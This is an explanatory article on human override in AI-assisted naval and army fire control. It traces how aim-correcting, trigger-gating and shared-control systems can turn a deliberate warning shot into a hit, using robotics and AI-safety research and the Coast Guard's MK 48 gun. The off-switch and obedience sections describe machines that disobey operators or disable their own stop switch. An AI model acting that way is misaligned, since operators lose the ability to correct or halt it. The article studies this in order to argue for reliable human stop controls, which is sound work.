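# Human override and the operator's intent in AI-assisted weapon fire control

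## How weapon fire control works and where the operator's intent enters

A fire control system uses sensors, computation and actuators to work out where a weapon must point, and sometimes to point or fire it. Such systems exist because a projectile takes time to arrive. In the late nineteenth century, naval guns gained enough range that a ship could move a good distance while a shell was in the air, so navies began using mechanical calculators to work out where to aim. According to Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopaedia, submarines, anti-aircraft guns, aircraft, tanks and some rifles have since acquired similar systems, which do a human gunner's task faster and more accurately. That task is to hit the target, which is usually what the operator wants too.

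The operator of a gun (the person who aims, selects targets or authorises fire) sometimes intends to miss. For example, the captain of a US Coast Guard cutter may order a warning shot 80 yards ahead of a boat. The operator selects the boat at the gun console, and the system computes how to point the gun so that the round and the boat arrive at the same place at the same time. Aswegan and Rowland used this case in *Gun Weapon System MK 48 for the United States Coast Guard* to explain why the US Navy's gun engineers designed a separate mode for warning fire. Earlier systems aimed to hit by default, so the operator had to work out a correction that moved the aim point 80 yards forward and enter it before firing. Without that correction, the operator would have been firing at the people the captain meant to warn.

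In that case, the captain, the operator and the computer all have the same boat as the target, nothing has broken, and the computer calculates correctly. The problem is that the system's goal differs from what the operator wants the shot to do. This is the intent problem, and it depends on the difference between the target and the aim point. The aim point is the place where the round is meant to arrive, which need not be on the target, but the everyday phrase "aiming at" blurs the two.

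### From detection to firing

*Optimizing Armament Systems with Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Tillinghast, Wright and Hohil, 2019) divides an engagement into six stages, from identifying and tracking a target to assessing the result. Human and machine share the work differently at each stage, and how they share it has changed over time.

For a long time, people detected targets by looking for them. In an M1 Abrams tank, the commander scans for threats and picks one. When a reporter for Breaking Defense tried an experimental US Army turret in October 2020, software had already searched the infrared video and displayed pictures of what it had classed as valid targets along the edge of a touchscreen. They included dummies of soldiers and vehicles, and a real pick-up truck. The operator still chose the target, but from those the software had selected. Guns can also use information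 from beyond their own sights. *NSWCDD delivers next-generation MK 38 defense system* (Kunstmann, 2026) reports that the newest version of a close-in gun dating from 1977 connects fully to Aegis, the combat system of the Navy's larger warships.

The next step is the lock, in which the operator selects an object for the system to track. On the cutter, the operator marks a radar return or a track symbol on a map display, the optical sight turns to that position to show the operator what is there, and the operator then enters the target's category, such as a surface vessel. These inputs identify the object of interest but don't specify what should happen to it.

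After the lock, the machine uses successive measurements to estimate where the target is and how it is moving, then predicts where it will be when the round arrives. The simplest prediction is the present position plus velocity multiplied by time of flight. A boat making 20 knots covers about 30 metres in three seconds, so a round with a three-second flight must go to a point 30 metres further along the boat's course. Real systems also account for wind, air density, barrel wear and the motion of the firing ship, and they rely on assumptions about the target. The Royal Navy's anti-aircraft computers of the Second World War, for example, calculated as if an aircraft would keep its speed, direction and height until the shell reached it. The calculation always solves for a hit, and no term in it represents an operator's intent to miss.

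The operator's purpose is most likely to shape an engagement when someone chooses how to carry it out. On the cutter, the operator selects the method, the tactic and the number of rounds. On the Army's experimental turret, the software made much of this choice. When the operator tapped an infantry target, the system brought up a burst of airbursting shells without further instruction, while for a vehicle it recommended a single armour-piercing round. The tap that selected a target had also become an instruction to destroy it by a particular means.

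Pointing a gun used to be manual work even when a computer calculated the aim. In a British warship of the 1940s, sailors in the turrets moved the guns until they matched an indicator driven by the central computer. Motors now follow the computer directly. Moving a gun can signal intent before anyone fires. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL) lists aiming or directing weapons among the acts that may show hostile intent in its 2009 handbook on rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may use force. Aswegan and Rowland evidently had this in mind, since their system can complete every step up to readiness to fire without moving the gun, which conceals the captain's intentions. On the experimental turret, once the operator had taken the safety off, selecting a target also pointed a cannon at it.

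After someone fires, the operator on the cutter watches the splashes, enters adjustments and fires again. This step again requires human judgement, because whether a splash ahead of the bow is an error depends on what the shot was for.

### Advice, trigger gating and aim steering

A fire-control system can help with a shot by showing the operator where to aim, by controlling when the weapon fires, or by moving the weapon. How much control the operator has over the shot differs in each case.

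Fire control that only gives advice through a sight leaves the most to the operator. In many aircraft, the computer projects a mark, called the "pipper", onto the pilot's display to show where the target must appear for the guns to hit it. The pilot flies the aircraft until the mark and target coincide, then fires. A pilot who wants to miss can put the mark somewhere else, because the computer cannot aim or fire the guns itself.

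Trigger gating means holding back a shot the operator has called for until the system predicts a hit. Military Wiki describes an early precursor, a bombing computer in use by the start of the Vietnam War. The pilot designated the target and "consented" to the release, and the computer dropped the bomb some seconds later, at the point it had calculated. On some aircraft the gun likewise fires by itself once the sight mark and target line up, which removes the delay of the pilot's reaction. In all these systems, the operator's command means "fire when ready" rather than "fire now". This helps an operator who wants a hit, but one who wants a near miss may get no shot at all, because the system never predicts a hit. The delay also raises the question of whether an operator who has consented can withdraw that consent before the weapon is released or fired.

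With aim steering, the system moves the barrel or turret toward the point it has computed. This changes where the round goes, so the system can replace the operator's shot with a different one, whereas gating only changes when a round leaves and can at worst block the shot. If the operator points a little ahead of a boat, a steering system locked on that boat cannot distinguish a deliberate offset from poor aim unless the designers have given the operator a way to indicate that the offset is deliberate.

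Some turrets aim themselves and then wait for approval to fire. The one at Aberdeen needed one more button press to fire, which the Army had disabled for visiting reporters. Tillinghast and colleagues describe an Army system that classifies an incoming threat, picks the best of the weapons connected to it, aims that weapon and asks a soldier to approve the engagement, all in less than a second. They also mention a faster method, in which commanders approve a zone of airspace before there is any particular target, and the system may then engage a threat that enters it.

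A tank crew's routine shows which manual steps such a turret removes. In the Abrams, the commander swings the turret toward the target. The gunner then centres the target in the sight, chooses between cannon and machine gun, tells the computer which ammunition is loaded, measures the range with a laser and fires. A trained crew does this in seconds, but the Army had good reason to want it faster, because the side that sees and shoots first usually survives a tank battle. Each manual step also gave the crew a chance to hesitate, change its mind or deliberately aim off target. When the system instead asks for approval, the operator can only answer yes or no. Answering no holds fire, but the operator has no obvious way to request a warning shot.

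### Lawful intentions other than a hit

A warning shot is deliberately aimed to miss and is meant to make someone stop or turn away. The handbook on the law of naval operations that the U.S. Marine Corps (2022) issued with the Navy and Coast Guard treats it as a signal, usually to a vessel that risks disabling fire or worse if it does not obey. IIHL extends the idea to people and aircraft and adds that the shot must not be intended to cause damage or injury. The U.S. Code's *Title 14—Coast Guard* normally requires a warning gun before a ship fires at or into another vessel.

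Disabling fire is aimed at part of a vessel or vehicle, such as its engine, to stop it without destroying it. The naval handbook confines it to the rudder or propulsion equipment of a vessel that has ignored earlier warnings. The U.S. Coast Guard describes a case off Point Loma, California, in which a boat's operator ignored a warning and a series of more disruptive tactics. The Coast Guard crew then came alongside, and one of them fired into the outboard motor on instruction. Disabling fire, unlike a warning shot, requires a hit, but a system that counts any strike on the hull as a success can still defeat the weapon operator's purpose. The person steering may also be only a few feet from the outboard motor.

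Other intentions have no aim point of their own. Soldiers fire to suppress, which means shooting near opponents to keep them behind cover. The value of this fire lies in its timing and volume, so a weapon that waited for a predicted hit could withhold it when it was needed. Soldiers also routinely hold fire, break off an engagement, or switch to a different target. The model targeting checklist in the IIHL handbook has ten questions for planners. Six can end in an instruction not to attack, and another sends the planner back to the beginning with a new target. Even the final permission to attack comes with a duty to keep watching and reassess if circumstances change. Planners use this checklist, not gunners, but their decisions still have to reach the weapon. A system that represents only "locked" and "hit" can register holding fire as an untouched trigger. To break off, someone must also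 be able to cancel the lock and any shot still waiting on a prediction.

### The loop, overrides and the safe state

Debates about autonomous weapons classify systems by the human's place in a "loop" of decisions. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon engages only what a person has chosen or approved. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can engage targets unprompted, but a person supervises it and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without supervision. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches the first two to the "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" categories in the US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The White House has since ordered the Pentagon to review that directive. The labels describe who selects the target and who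 may intervene, but not whether the machine has any representation of what the person wants. Under the 2023 text, a weapon remains semi-autonomous even if the machine handles the "timing of when to fire", provided that an operator selected the target. The cutter's operator was fully in the loop, having chosen the boat and fired the gun, but the system still aimed to hit.

An override is an action by which one party, human or machine, cancels or replaces the other's command. A supervisor who stops an engagement overrides the machine, but machines also override people, often for good reason. The cutter's fire-control computer prevents the gun from pointing toward the ship's own superstructure, although the gun mount alone would allow it. It also delays an order to reload until the current salvo has ended, because a hurried operator is likely to give that order too soon.

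Override authority is the rule that determines whose command prevails. Designers may write it down or leave it implicit in how the controls work. Few gunners would object to a machine that stops them from shooting their own ship. A gated trigger also lets the machine block a shot, but on the much weaker grounds that it predicts a miss. The rule can differ between commands, so a designer can let the machine block a command to fire but not a command to stop.

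A fail-safe system is designed to enter a particular condition, called a safe state, when something fails. For example, if the cutter's gun lost contact with the fire-control computer and then regained it, the gun could swing abruptly to follow the computer's current orders and surprise the officer of the watch. Aswegan and Rowland therefore have the operator approve the reconnection after a long interruption before the gun follows the computer's orders again.

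The safe state is hard to choose because it depends on the situation. Holding fire is safe for a boat that the crew means only to warn, but it may be fatal for a ship with a missile coming at it. The Department of Defense recognizes this in its definition of failure, which states that reducing risk to acceptable levels does not mean never engaging targets. A safe state also helps only if the system can detect that something is wrong. When a gun hits a boat that the operators meant to miss, every component may be working as designed, in which case no fault triggers the safe state.

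## Why an aim-correcting system can turn a deliberate miss into a hit

An aim-correcting system needs a measure of error, and the obvious choice is the distance between the target and where the round will arrive. Engineers call the quantity a controller is designed to minimize its objective function.

Suppose a small boat is heading straight for a patrol vessel, and let x be the distance in metres by which a round will pass to the right of the boat's centre. A controller built to hit the boat minimises x², which is smallest when x is 0. An operator who wants to put a warning shot 3 metres to the right needs to minimise (x − 3)², which is smallest when x is 3. When the operator aims there, the controller measures an error of 9, which it can remove only by moving the round onto the boat, raising the operator's error from 0 to 9. Better sensors and faster motors increase the operator's error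 because they bring x closer to 0.

A squared distance also fails to capture the operator's objective because it penalises errors to the left and right equally. A round that lands 3 metres too far to the right still works as a warning, while one that lands 3 metres too far to the left hits the boat. To represent what the operator wants, a controller would need an area the round must stay out of as well as a point to aim for.

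Trigger gating uses the same measure to time the shot. It can block a deliberate near miss or, worse, turn it into a hit. If the operator holds the trigger while swinging the barrel across the boat toward open water, the gate can release the round when the barrel points at the boat.

### Blending the operator's command with the machine's

Aim steering can also be partial, with the operator and the machine each contributing to where the barrel points. Roboticists call this shared control or shared autonomy, and they have studied it mostly with robot arms that a person drives by joystick while a computer helps. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that a wide range of earlier methods fit one formula:

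u = (1 − a) × h + a × m

Here h is the human's command, m is the machine's command, and u is the command that reaches the motors. The machine's share of control, a, ranges from 0 (full human control) to 1 (full machine control). *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) called this linear blending a de facto standard, and *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) still describes it as a common starting point.

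The formula carries over to a gun if both commands are angles measured from the direction that would produce a hit, which makes the machine's command 0. Suppose the boat is 500 metres away and the operator aims 6 mils to the right. A mil spans about one metre at a thousand metres, so the operator's aim would miss by 3 metres. With a machine share of a = 0.8, the barrel ends up at 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.2 mils, and the round passes 0.6 metres from the boat's centre. If the boat is 2 metres wide, that is a hit, as it would be for any machine share above two-thirds. At a = 0.8, the Coast Guard captain's 80 yards would shrink to 16.

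Smaller shares cause a different problem, since a blended action may be worse than either command alone (*Natural Gradient Shared Control*, 2020). With a = 0.5, the round in this example passes 1.5 metres from the centre, half a metre outside the hull, so it misses but is much too close for a warning shot.

An operator who knew the machine's share could compensate by aiming further off. To miss by 6 mils when a = 0.8, the operator would have to command an offset of 30 mils. But if the machine's share then dropped to 0, perhaps because the system lost its lock, the round would go 15 metres wide, possibly toward someone else.

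With a = 1, no amount of compensation works. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that blending never leaves a robot stuck where no user input can move it, unless the machine's command always exactly cancels the user's, or the machine has full control and commands the robot to stay where it is. A fully steered turret meets the second condition once it points at a stationary target.

*Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) describes "policy shaping", in which the machine uses the human's command as information about what to do and then computes the only command that reaches the robot, instead of blending the two. Users reported less comfort with this approach, even though it performed better in some scenarios. A turret that aims itself at whatever the operator taps on a screen works in much the same way, since the operator's input affects the choice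 of target but does not directly steer the turret.

### Inferring that a miss is deliberate

A system could leave the operator's offset alone if it could work out that the offset was deliberate. The standard method is Bayes' rule. The system starts with a prior probability for each possible intention, then updates it according to how well that intention explains the operator's actions. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any weapon.

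Suppose the system allows for two intentions. An operator who means to hit produces offsets that follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 mils. An operator who means to miss to the right produces offsets spread evenly between 3 and 20 mils. The system measures an offset of 6 mils. The probability density at 6 mils is about 0.0022 if the operator means to hit and about 0.059 if the operator means to miss, so this offset is about 27 times as likely if the operator means to miss.

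The conclusion also depends on the prior probability that the operator means to miss. If that is 0.05, the odds are 19 to 1 against a deliberate miss before the observation and about 27 to 19 in favour after it, which is a probability of 0.58. The table gives the result for other priors and offsets.

| Prior probability of "means to miss" | After a 4-mil offset | After a 6-mil offset | After an 8-mil offset |
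|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

If the prior probability that the operator means to miss is 0, it stays at 0 whatever the operator does, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence. Designers who never thought about warning shots have in effect set this prior to 0. Their system will treat an offset of any size as a bad attempt to hit.

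Even when a system includes "means to miss" among the operator's possible intentions, a close warning shot looks like poor aim. At an offset of 4 mils, the evidence favours a deliberate miss by only about 2 to 1, because people who are trying to hit also make errors of that size. If operators rarely fire warning shots, an accurate prior for a deliberate miss will be low, and the system will need a larger offset to infer that the operator meant to miss.

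Suppose the system sets its share of control equal to the probability that the operator means to hit. With a prior of 0.05, a 6-mil offset shrinks to 3.5 mils, and the round still misses the boat by 0.75 metres. A warning shot aimed closer to the boat, with a 4-mil offset, gets a stronger correction. Its offset shrinks to 0.4 mils, and the round hits the boat 0.2 metres from its centre.

Four independent readings of 4 mils would raise a prior of 0.05 to a posterior of 0.54. But several readings from one steady hold are not independent, because a badly adjusted sight would also produce the same offset every time.

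### Intentions missing from the system's list

Robots that help people with household tasks face the same difficulty. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) measured what happens when the person's real goal is missing from the robot's list of possible goals. They call the list a hypothesis space, and call it misspecified when the real goal is missing. They argue that tracking uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. A system that is unsure between "target A" and "target B" still treats everything the operator does as evidence for one or the other, and doesn't allow for the possibility that both are wrong.

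In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with a simulated robot arm. They moved the arm along the best path to a goal that the system didn't know about. Neither of the two goals on its list explained the movement well, but one fit it better than the other. Because the probabilities on the list must add up to 1, the probability of that wrong goal quickly rose to 1. A system that tied its share of control to this probability would have taken all control from the user.

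To fix this, both groups estimate how well each goal explains the person's input in absolute terms, as well as relative to the other goals, and call the result situational confidence. In Zurek and colleagues' version, the machine's share of control is 1 − 1/β, where β is its confidence in the most likely goal, or 0 if β is 1 or less. A β of 5 gives the machine a share of 0.8, and if no goal fits, the person gets full control. They tested this method on 11 users. When the goal was missing from the list, users made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with ordinary blending, and did about as well as with no assistance. When the goal was on the list, the new method helped about as much as ordinary blending.

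A confidence check of this kind would protect some warning shots even if the designers had never thought of them. In the example above, an operator who means to hit is off by 6 mils or more, either way, only about once in 370 shots, so a 6-mil offset suggests that something is missing from the list. Errors of 4 mils or more are much more common, at about once in 22 shots, so a system that handed back control at 4 mils would often withdraw its help from operators who were simply aiming badly and needed it.

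Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a goal missing from its list for slight noise in the person's input. They also found that a missing goal can resemble one on the list. They asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup while keeping the cup away from their own bodies, a goal not on the robot's list. From one starting position, the robot's confidence was low for every goal, as intended. From another, some people's movements also happened to keep the cup away from a laptop, and the robot became confident that they were trying to protect the laptop. A warning shot ahead of a boat crossing the operator's view could cause a similar mistake, because a deliberate miss ahead of the bow may look like an attempted hit that overestimated the boat's speed.

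A system that detects that no goal fits the operator's input still needs a rule for what to do next. Zurek and colleagues return control to the person. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone might stop and ask for clarification, but that one doing its own task near someone could ignore corrections it can't explain and continue. A gun that steers its own aim and ignores unexplained input would discard the operator's offset and fire at the boat. Two systems that detect the mismatch equally well could therefore give the operator completely different authority to override them.

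*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) tested how a missing goal affects the person at the controls. Eighteen people used a real robot arm to grasp an object that stood behind two others. One version of the assistance included only the two front objects as possible goals, so it kept pulling the arm toward them. Users were significantly slower with it than without assistance, and nobody preferred it. Their average frustration was 5.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.6 without assistance. One user complained, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" They could finish the task only because the researchers had capped the machine's share of control at 0.8. In the gunnery example, the same cap lets the round hit the boat. A gunner may have only one shot, and so may not have the time these users had to keep pushing against the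 machine.

Belsare and colleagues also tested a version that used a camera to build its own list of goals, and most users preferred it for this task. That approach would not help much with warning shots. The software removed the table and the background from the camera's view, grouped what remained into objects, and treated the centre of each object as a possible goal. Warning shots are usually aimed at empty water or bare ground, which such software would discard before inferring anything.

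### When a machine should defer to its operator

It might seem best for a machine to do as it's told if it can't reliably infer what its operator wants. AI safety researchers have asked when a machine trying to serve a person's interests would choose to obey.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action without knowing its value to a human. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is at least as good as either alternative, and strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

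Suppose, using invented values, that firing at a boat is worth 10 if the captain wants a hit and −50 if the captain wants only a warning, and that holding fire is worth 0. The machine estimates a 0.1 probability that the captain wants a warning. Firing immediately is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. Waiting for an operator who always decides correctly is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the operator allows a shot only when the captain wants a hit. Operator errors make waiting less valuable, but it remains the better choice until the operator is wrong about 36% of the time.

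If the machine instead assigns a probability of 0.01 to a warning shot, waiting is better only while the operator is wrong less than about 5% of the time. If it assigns a probability of 0, waiting is never better, and it is worse whenever the operator might make a mistake. A prior of 0 therefore prevents the system from recognising a warning shot and also removes any calculated benefit from letting the operator stop it.

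Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is

σ² × (how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's value) − |μ| × (the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and the human has good judgment, and less when it strongly favours one choice and the human seems likely to overrule it by mistake. For example, a toddler travelling alone in a self-driving car shouldn't have a large red off switch. Making the robot as uncertain as possible isn't a solution, because it then can't choose useful actions to propose.

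The result depends on several assumptions that may not hold for weapons:

- **Delay costs nothing.** In the game, an action that the human approves is worth as much as one the robot takes immediately. With a missile approaching a ship, waiting could cost the ship.
- **The human's decision is the robot's only source of information.** Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, gather information and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this among the conditions on which deference depends.
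- **Human error follows a simple pattern.** The original model assumes that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original's assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic and extends the result to arbitrary ones. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises an earlier reformulation for treating an irrational human as someone who minimises their own utility. A tired gunner makes mistakes, but doesn't systematically pick the worst option.
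- **The machine knows what the human knows.** *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine which learns human preferences will shut down when it should, provided that several conditions hold. One is that the machine knows everything the human has observed. A captain may have heard a radio call from the boat that never reached the fire-control computer.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that if a machine obeys a shutdown command only because its model of human preferences implies that it should, an error in that model can remove the reason to obey. Carey favours systems whose obedience depends on much less, such as one small, verified module. On a weapon, this would favour a stop control that works regardless of what the aiming software has calculated. The designers of a fire-control computer normally decide whether its off switch stays working, and Carey's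 argument gives them a reason not to leave that decision to the software.

The off-switch game covers only an order to stop. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that receives a series of orders of any kind, uses them to learn what the person wants, and decides each time whether to obey. The paper proves that always obeying is best only if the person never gives a wrong order. Otherwise, a robot with a correct model can do better by sometimes disobeying, just as a good aiming system improves on a shaky hand.

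But this advantage depends on the model being right. Milli and colleagues show that their robot follows an order only if some preference in its model would make that order the best choice. Suppose an aiming system's model covers only whether the operator prefers to aim closer to the target or farther from it. The operator can aim at the boat's centre, 3 metres away from it, or 15 metres away. The best choice is the centre if the system learns that the operator prefers to be close, and 15 metres if it learns the opposite. Neither preference makes 3 metres the best choice, so the system would never follow an order to aim there, however often the operator repeated it.

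In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked something the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included things the person didn't care about obeyed more than necessary but still did well in the long run. The researchers therefore recommend erring toward including more in the model and toward obedience. They also propose a check in which the robot obeys its first few orders unconditionally (ten in their simulation) while calculating what it would have done by itself. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. A weapon's designers could run such a check on a firing range, but it would reveal that the model didn't account for deliberate misses only if the operators fired some during the test.

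### Explicit modes, inferred intent and fading assistance

The simplest way to protect a deliberate miss is to let the operator declare it by selecting a warning-shot mode. The system then doesn't have to infer the operator's intent, and the controller can minimise (x − 3)² instead of x². With a = 1, the round goes exactly where the operator intends, and the system can correct a shaky hand that might otherwise have put a warning shot into the boat. The setting should specify a distance, since a fixed angle gives a smaller miss at shorter range. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula also allows a simpler mode, in which the user sets the machine's share with a switch. Turning assistance off preserves the offset but also removes the aim correction.

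Switching modes takes time and attention. The 2025 review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* reports that frequent switching drastically slows people down and imposes a high mental load. That finding comes from robot arms whose users had to switch modes to control different joints. A gunner choosing between a hit and a warning shot would switch much less often, but might have to do it in a hurry. Operators can also forget which mode is active. Modes also help only with intentions that the designers anticipated.

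Inferring intent spares the operator the extra step. Recent research has focused on goals that designers didn't list in advance. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 12 people worked with a robot arm that could learn new goals, and the arm's assistance on unfamiliar tasks improved with repetition. A method that couldn't add new goals was slower on those tasks. Learning through repetition is less suited to warning shots than to household chores, because the system's first wrong guess may kill someone.

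An inference about the operator's intent can still be useful if the system doesn't use it to move the barrel. *GUIDER* (2026) argues for separating the estimate of what a user is trying to do from the decision about how the robot should intervene. In the example above, a system that calculated a 0.21 probability of a deliberate miss could hold fire and ask the operator, instead of correcting the aim on the basis of the other 0.79.

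Operators also need to know what the system has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) observes that users can't tell a robot has misunderstood them until its movement departs noticeably from what they wanted, and proposes that robots move so that their inferred goal is obvious. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) tests visual and audio signals instead, because movement alone may not reveal what the robot has inferred. A signal before the shot seems better suited to a gun, because the 4.8-mil correction in the blending example is only about a quarter of a degree, which an operator watching the barrel could easily miss.

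The remaining option is for assistance to fade when the operator resists it. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, eight people used a robot arm to grasp one of two objects, sometimes while the robot predicted the wrong one. When the prediction was wrong, a task took about 30 seconds longer, and strong assistance was worse than weak assistance. But when the robot headed for the wrong object, users quickly pushed the other way, which lowered its confidence and returned control to them. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) concludes that the machine's share of control should depend on its confidence in the user as well as in itself.

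*BlenDAgger* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that learn from a person's corrections. The person's share of control increases when their input differs from the robot's planned action, when the robot is uncertain, or when the person pushes hard on the controls. The change is gradual so that the person has time to react. On a gun, a deliberate offset of a few mils differs only slightly from the machine's aim and takes only a light touch, so the system may not register it as resistance. A gradual handover may also not finish before the gun fires. If the designers make the system yield more readily, it will also yield to operators who are simply aiming badly.

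These weaknesses favour an explicit mode for any deliberate miss that designers can foresee, with inference and fading as a backup for the rest. Average performance is a poor guide to whether the mode is needed when one error wastes half a minute and the other may kill someone. Dragan and Srinivasa calculated that strong assistance saved time overall if the robot was wrong in less than 16% of cases. If nearly all shots are meant to hit, a similar average would favour strong aim correction even if it defeated every warning shot, which might tempt a designer to skip the mode.

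Whether a fielded weapon actually turns deliberate misses into hits depends on whether it steers its aim, how large a share of control it takes, how quickly it yields, and whether the operator can tell it to miss. Theory can't establish these facts, which have to come from design documents, tests and service records. A sight that only gives advice has a = 0 and doesn't change the offset, while a gun with a warning-shot mode may have a = 1 and still miss as ordered. The robot-arm experiments don't answer the question either. Most of their participants were students or other people from university campuses, and they could correct the robot until the task was finished. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, the tasks took about half a minute.

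## A naval gun system built to fire warning shots

The Coast Guard cutter in the earlier examples carries the MK 48, a gun system whose designers gave operators an explicit way to miss on purpose. Aswegan and Rowland, its project manager and system engineer at the Naval Surface Warfare Center, explained their reasoning in a 2011 presentation. The MK 48, planned for eight large cutters, combines a Swedish 57-millimetre gun with a radar, an optical sight, an operator's console and the MK 160, a fire-control computer that the Navy approved for its destroyers in 1982. Aswegan and Rowland described part of their task as adapting the Navy's lethal tactics to non-lethal law enforcement.

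The Coast Guard wanted a gun that could fire warning shots from early on. Hackett's 2005 briefing, *Mk 110 Mod 0 / 57mm Naval Gun & Ammunition Certification Process*, lists warning and disabling shots among the requirements in the cutter's performance specification. Defense AT&L (2016) noted that guns suit warning shots better than missiles do.

The Navy's computer seems to have had no setting for warning shots. The training sheet *MK 34 Gun Fire Control System* lists four operating modes for an earlier version: one for ships, one for aircraft, one for targets the ship's own sensors can't track, and one for calibrating the gun. To warn a ship, a crew presumably used the mode for hitting ships and corrected the aim by hand.

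### How a manual correction could fail

The operator entered the correction as an angle in mils, but the captain gave the order in yards. The operator therefore had to convert it using the range:

correction in mils = 1,000 × offset ÷ range

At 4,000 yards, an 80-yard offset needs a correction of 20 mils. Aswegan and Rowland found two faults in this procedure.

The offset starts from whatever part of the vessel the system is tracking, but the captain wants 80 yards of open water ahead of the bow. If the system is tracking the middle of a ship 100 yards long, the bow is 50 yards ahead of that point, so a round that lands 80 yards ahead of the middle clears the bow by only 30 yards. The operator has to know which part of the ship the system is tracking and add the distance from there to the bow to the 80 yards.

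The other fault is that a fixed angle covers less distance as the range shrinks. A 20-mil correction spans 80 yards at a range of 4,000 yards but only 20 yards at 1,000. At a closing speed of 30 knots, the range falls from 4,000 to 1,000 yards in about three minutes.

The table combines both faults for the 100-yard ship, assuming that it is crossing at right angles to the line of fire.

| Range | Offset from the ship's middle with a 20-mil correction | Where the round goes | Correction needed to clear the bow by 80 yards |
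|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 yards | 80 yards | 30 yards ahead of the bow | 32.5 mils |
| 2,500 yards | 50 yards | At the bow | 52 mils |
| 1,000 yards | 20 yards | Into the hull, 30 yards behind the bow | 130 mils |

An operator who enters 20 mils at long range and does not change it will hit the ship once it comes within 2,500 yards, even though the setting was correct when entered.

A sideways correction is also incomplete unless the ship is crossing the line of fire at right angles. If the ship is approaching at 30 degrees to the line of fire, a point 80 yards ahead of it is only 40 yards to the side, as seen from the cutter, and about 70 yards closer. The operator would have to correct the range as well as the direction.

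### Warning fire as a separate method

The operator of an MK 48 can use warning, disabling and destructive fire as separate methods within a single engagement, so a crew whose warnings fail can move to disabling fire without starting a new one.

For warning fire, the operator sets the aim point as a distance ahead of the target's leading edge. The example in the presentation shows an aim point 102 yards ahead. Measuring from the leading edge removes the need to add part of the target's length. Using a distance instead of an angle lets the computer work out a new angle whenever the range changes.

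The operator sees a map centred on the target, with north at the top. It shows the line of fire to the aim point, the uncertainty in the target's position, the area where a ricochet could land, and other nearby vessels picked up by radar. The operator can move the aim point with a trackball without disrupting the current selection.

The uncertainty matters because the computer measures the 102 yards from its estimate of where the leading edge is. If that estimate is 30 yards too far back, the real gap is 72 yards. The ricochet area matters because a round aimed at the right distance from the bow can still bounce off the water and hit someone. *Warning Shots Hit Two Fishermen* (Koshy, 2015) reports that warning shots from an Indian Coast Guard ship ricocheted and injured two fishermen off the coast of Kerala after their boat fled an inspection.

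The map provides information, but the operator makes the decision. The operator has to notice if a fishing boat lies inside the ricochet area and move the aim point, and also has to select the right method. Having all three methods available in one engagement makes escalation quick, but a single wrong selection could turn a warning into an attack.

### Separating the tracked point from the aim point

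Disabling fire is meant to hit a particular part of a vessel, which may be hard to track. In the MK 48, the aim point starts at the spot the optical sight is tracking, and the console operator can move it away with the trackball. Aswegan and Rowland described three ways to use this.

In the simplest case, the sight tracks the part of the vessel that the crew wants to hit, so the track point and the aim point are the same. But a low or oddly shaped stern is hard to track steadily. In that case, the sight's operator can track a larger, more exposed part of the vessel while the console operator moves the aim point to the stern.

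The third approach is for when the crew doubts the gun's accuracy, since it may not have fired for some time. The console operator places the aim point completely behind the vessel, watches where the rounds land, and moves the aim point forward onto the target only once the gun is shooting accurately. The early misses are deliberate, even though the crew eventually wants a hit. A system that treated these misses as errors and corrected the aim to the tracked point would fire the least reliable rounds into an occupied boat.

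This separation would still be necessary with better tracking. In Watermolen (2026), *The enduring power of Mark 160*, the programme's deputy manager mentions AI-powered optical tracking as one kind of capability the computer could bring to the fleet. Such a tracker might track a vessel's stern more steadily, but a person would still need to tell it whether to hit the stern, miss behind it or aim somewhere else.

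### Ammunition, firing limits and lost communications

The Coast Guard's law enforcement manual requires inert ammunition for warning shots and disabling fire. The gun's automatic loading can conflict with that rule. After firing, the gun always tries to load another round, and if it has run out of the type the operator ordered, it loads whatever type it has. The next round to be fired may therefore be explosive when the captain orders a warning shot.

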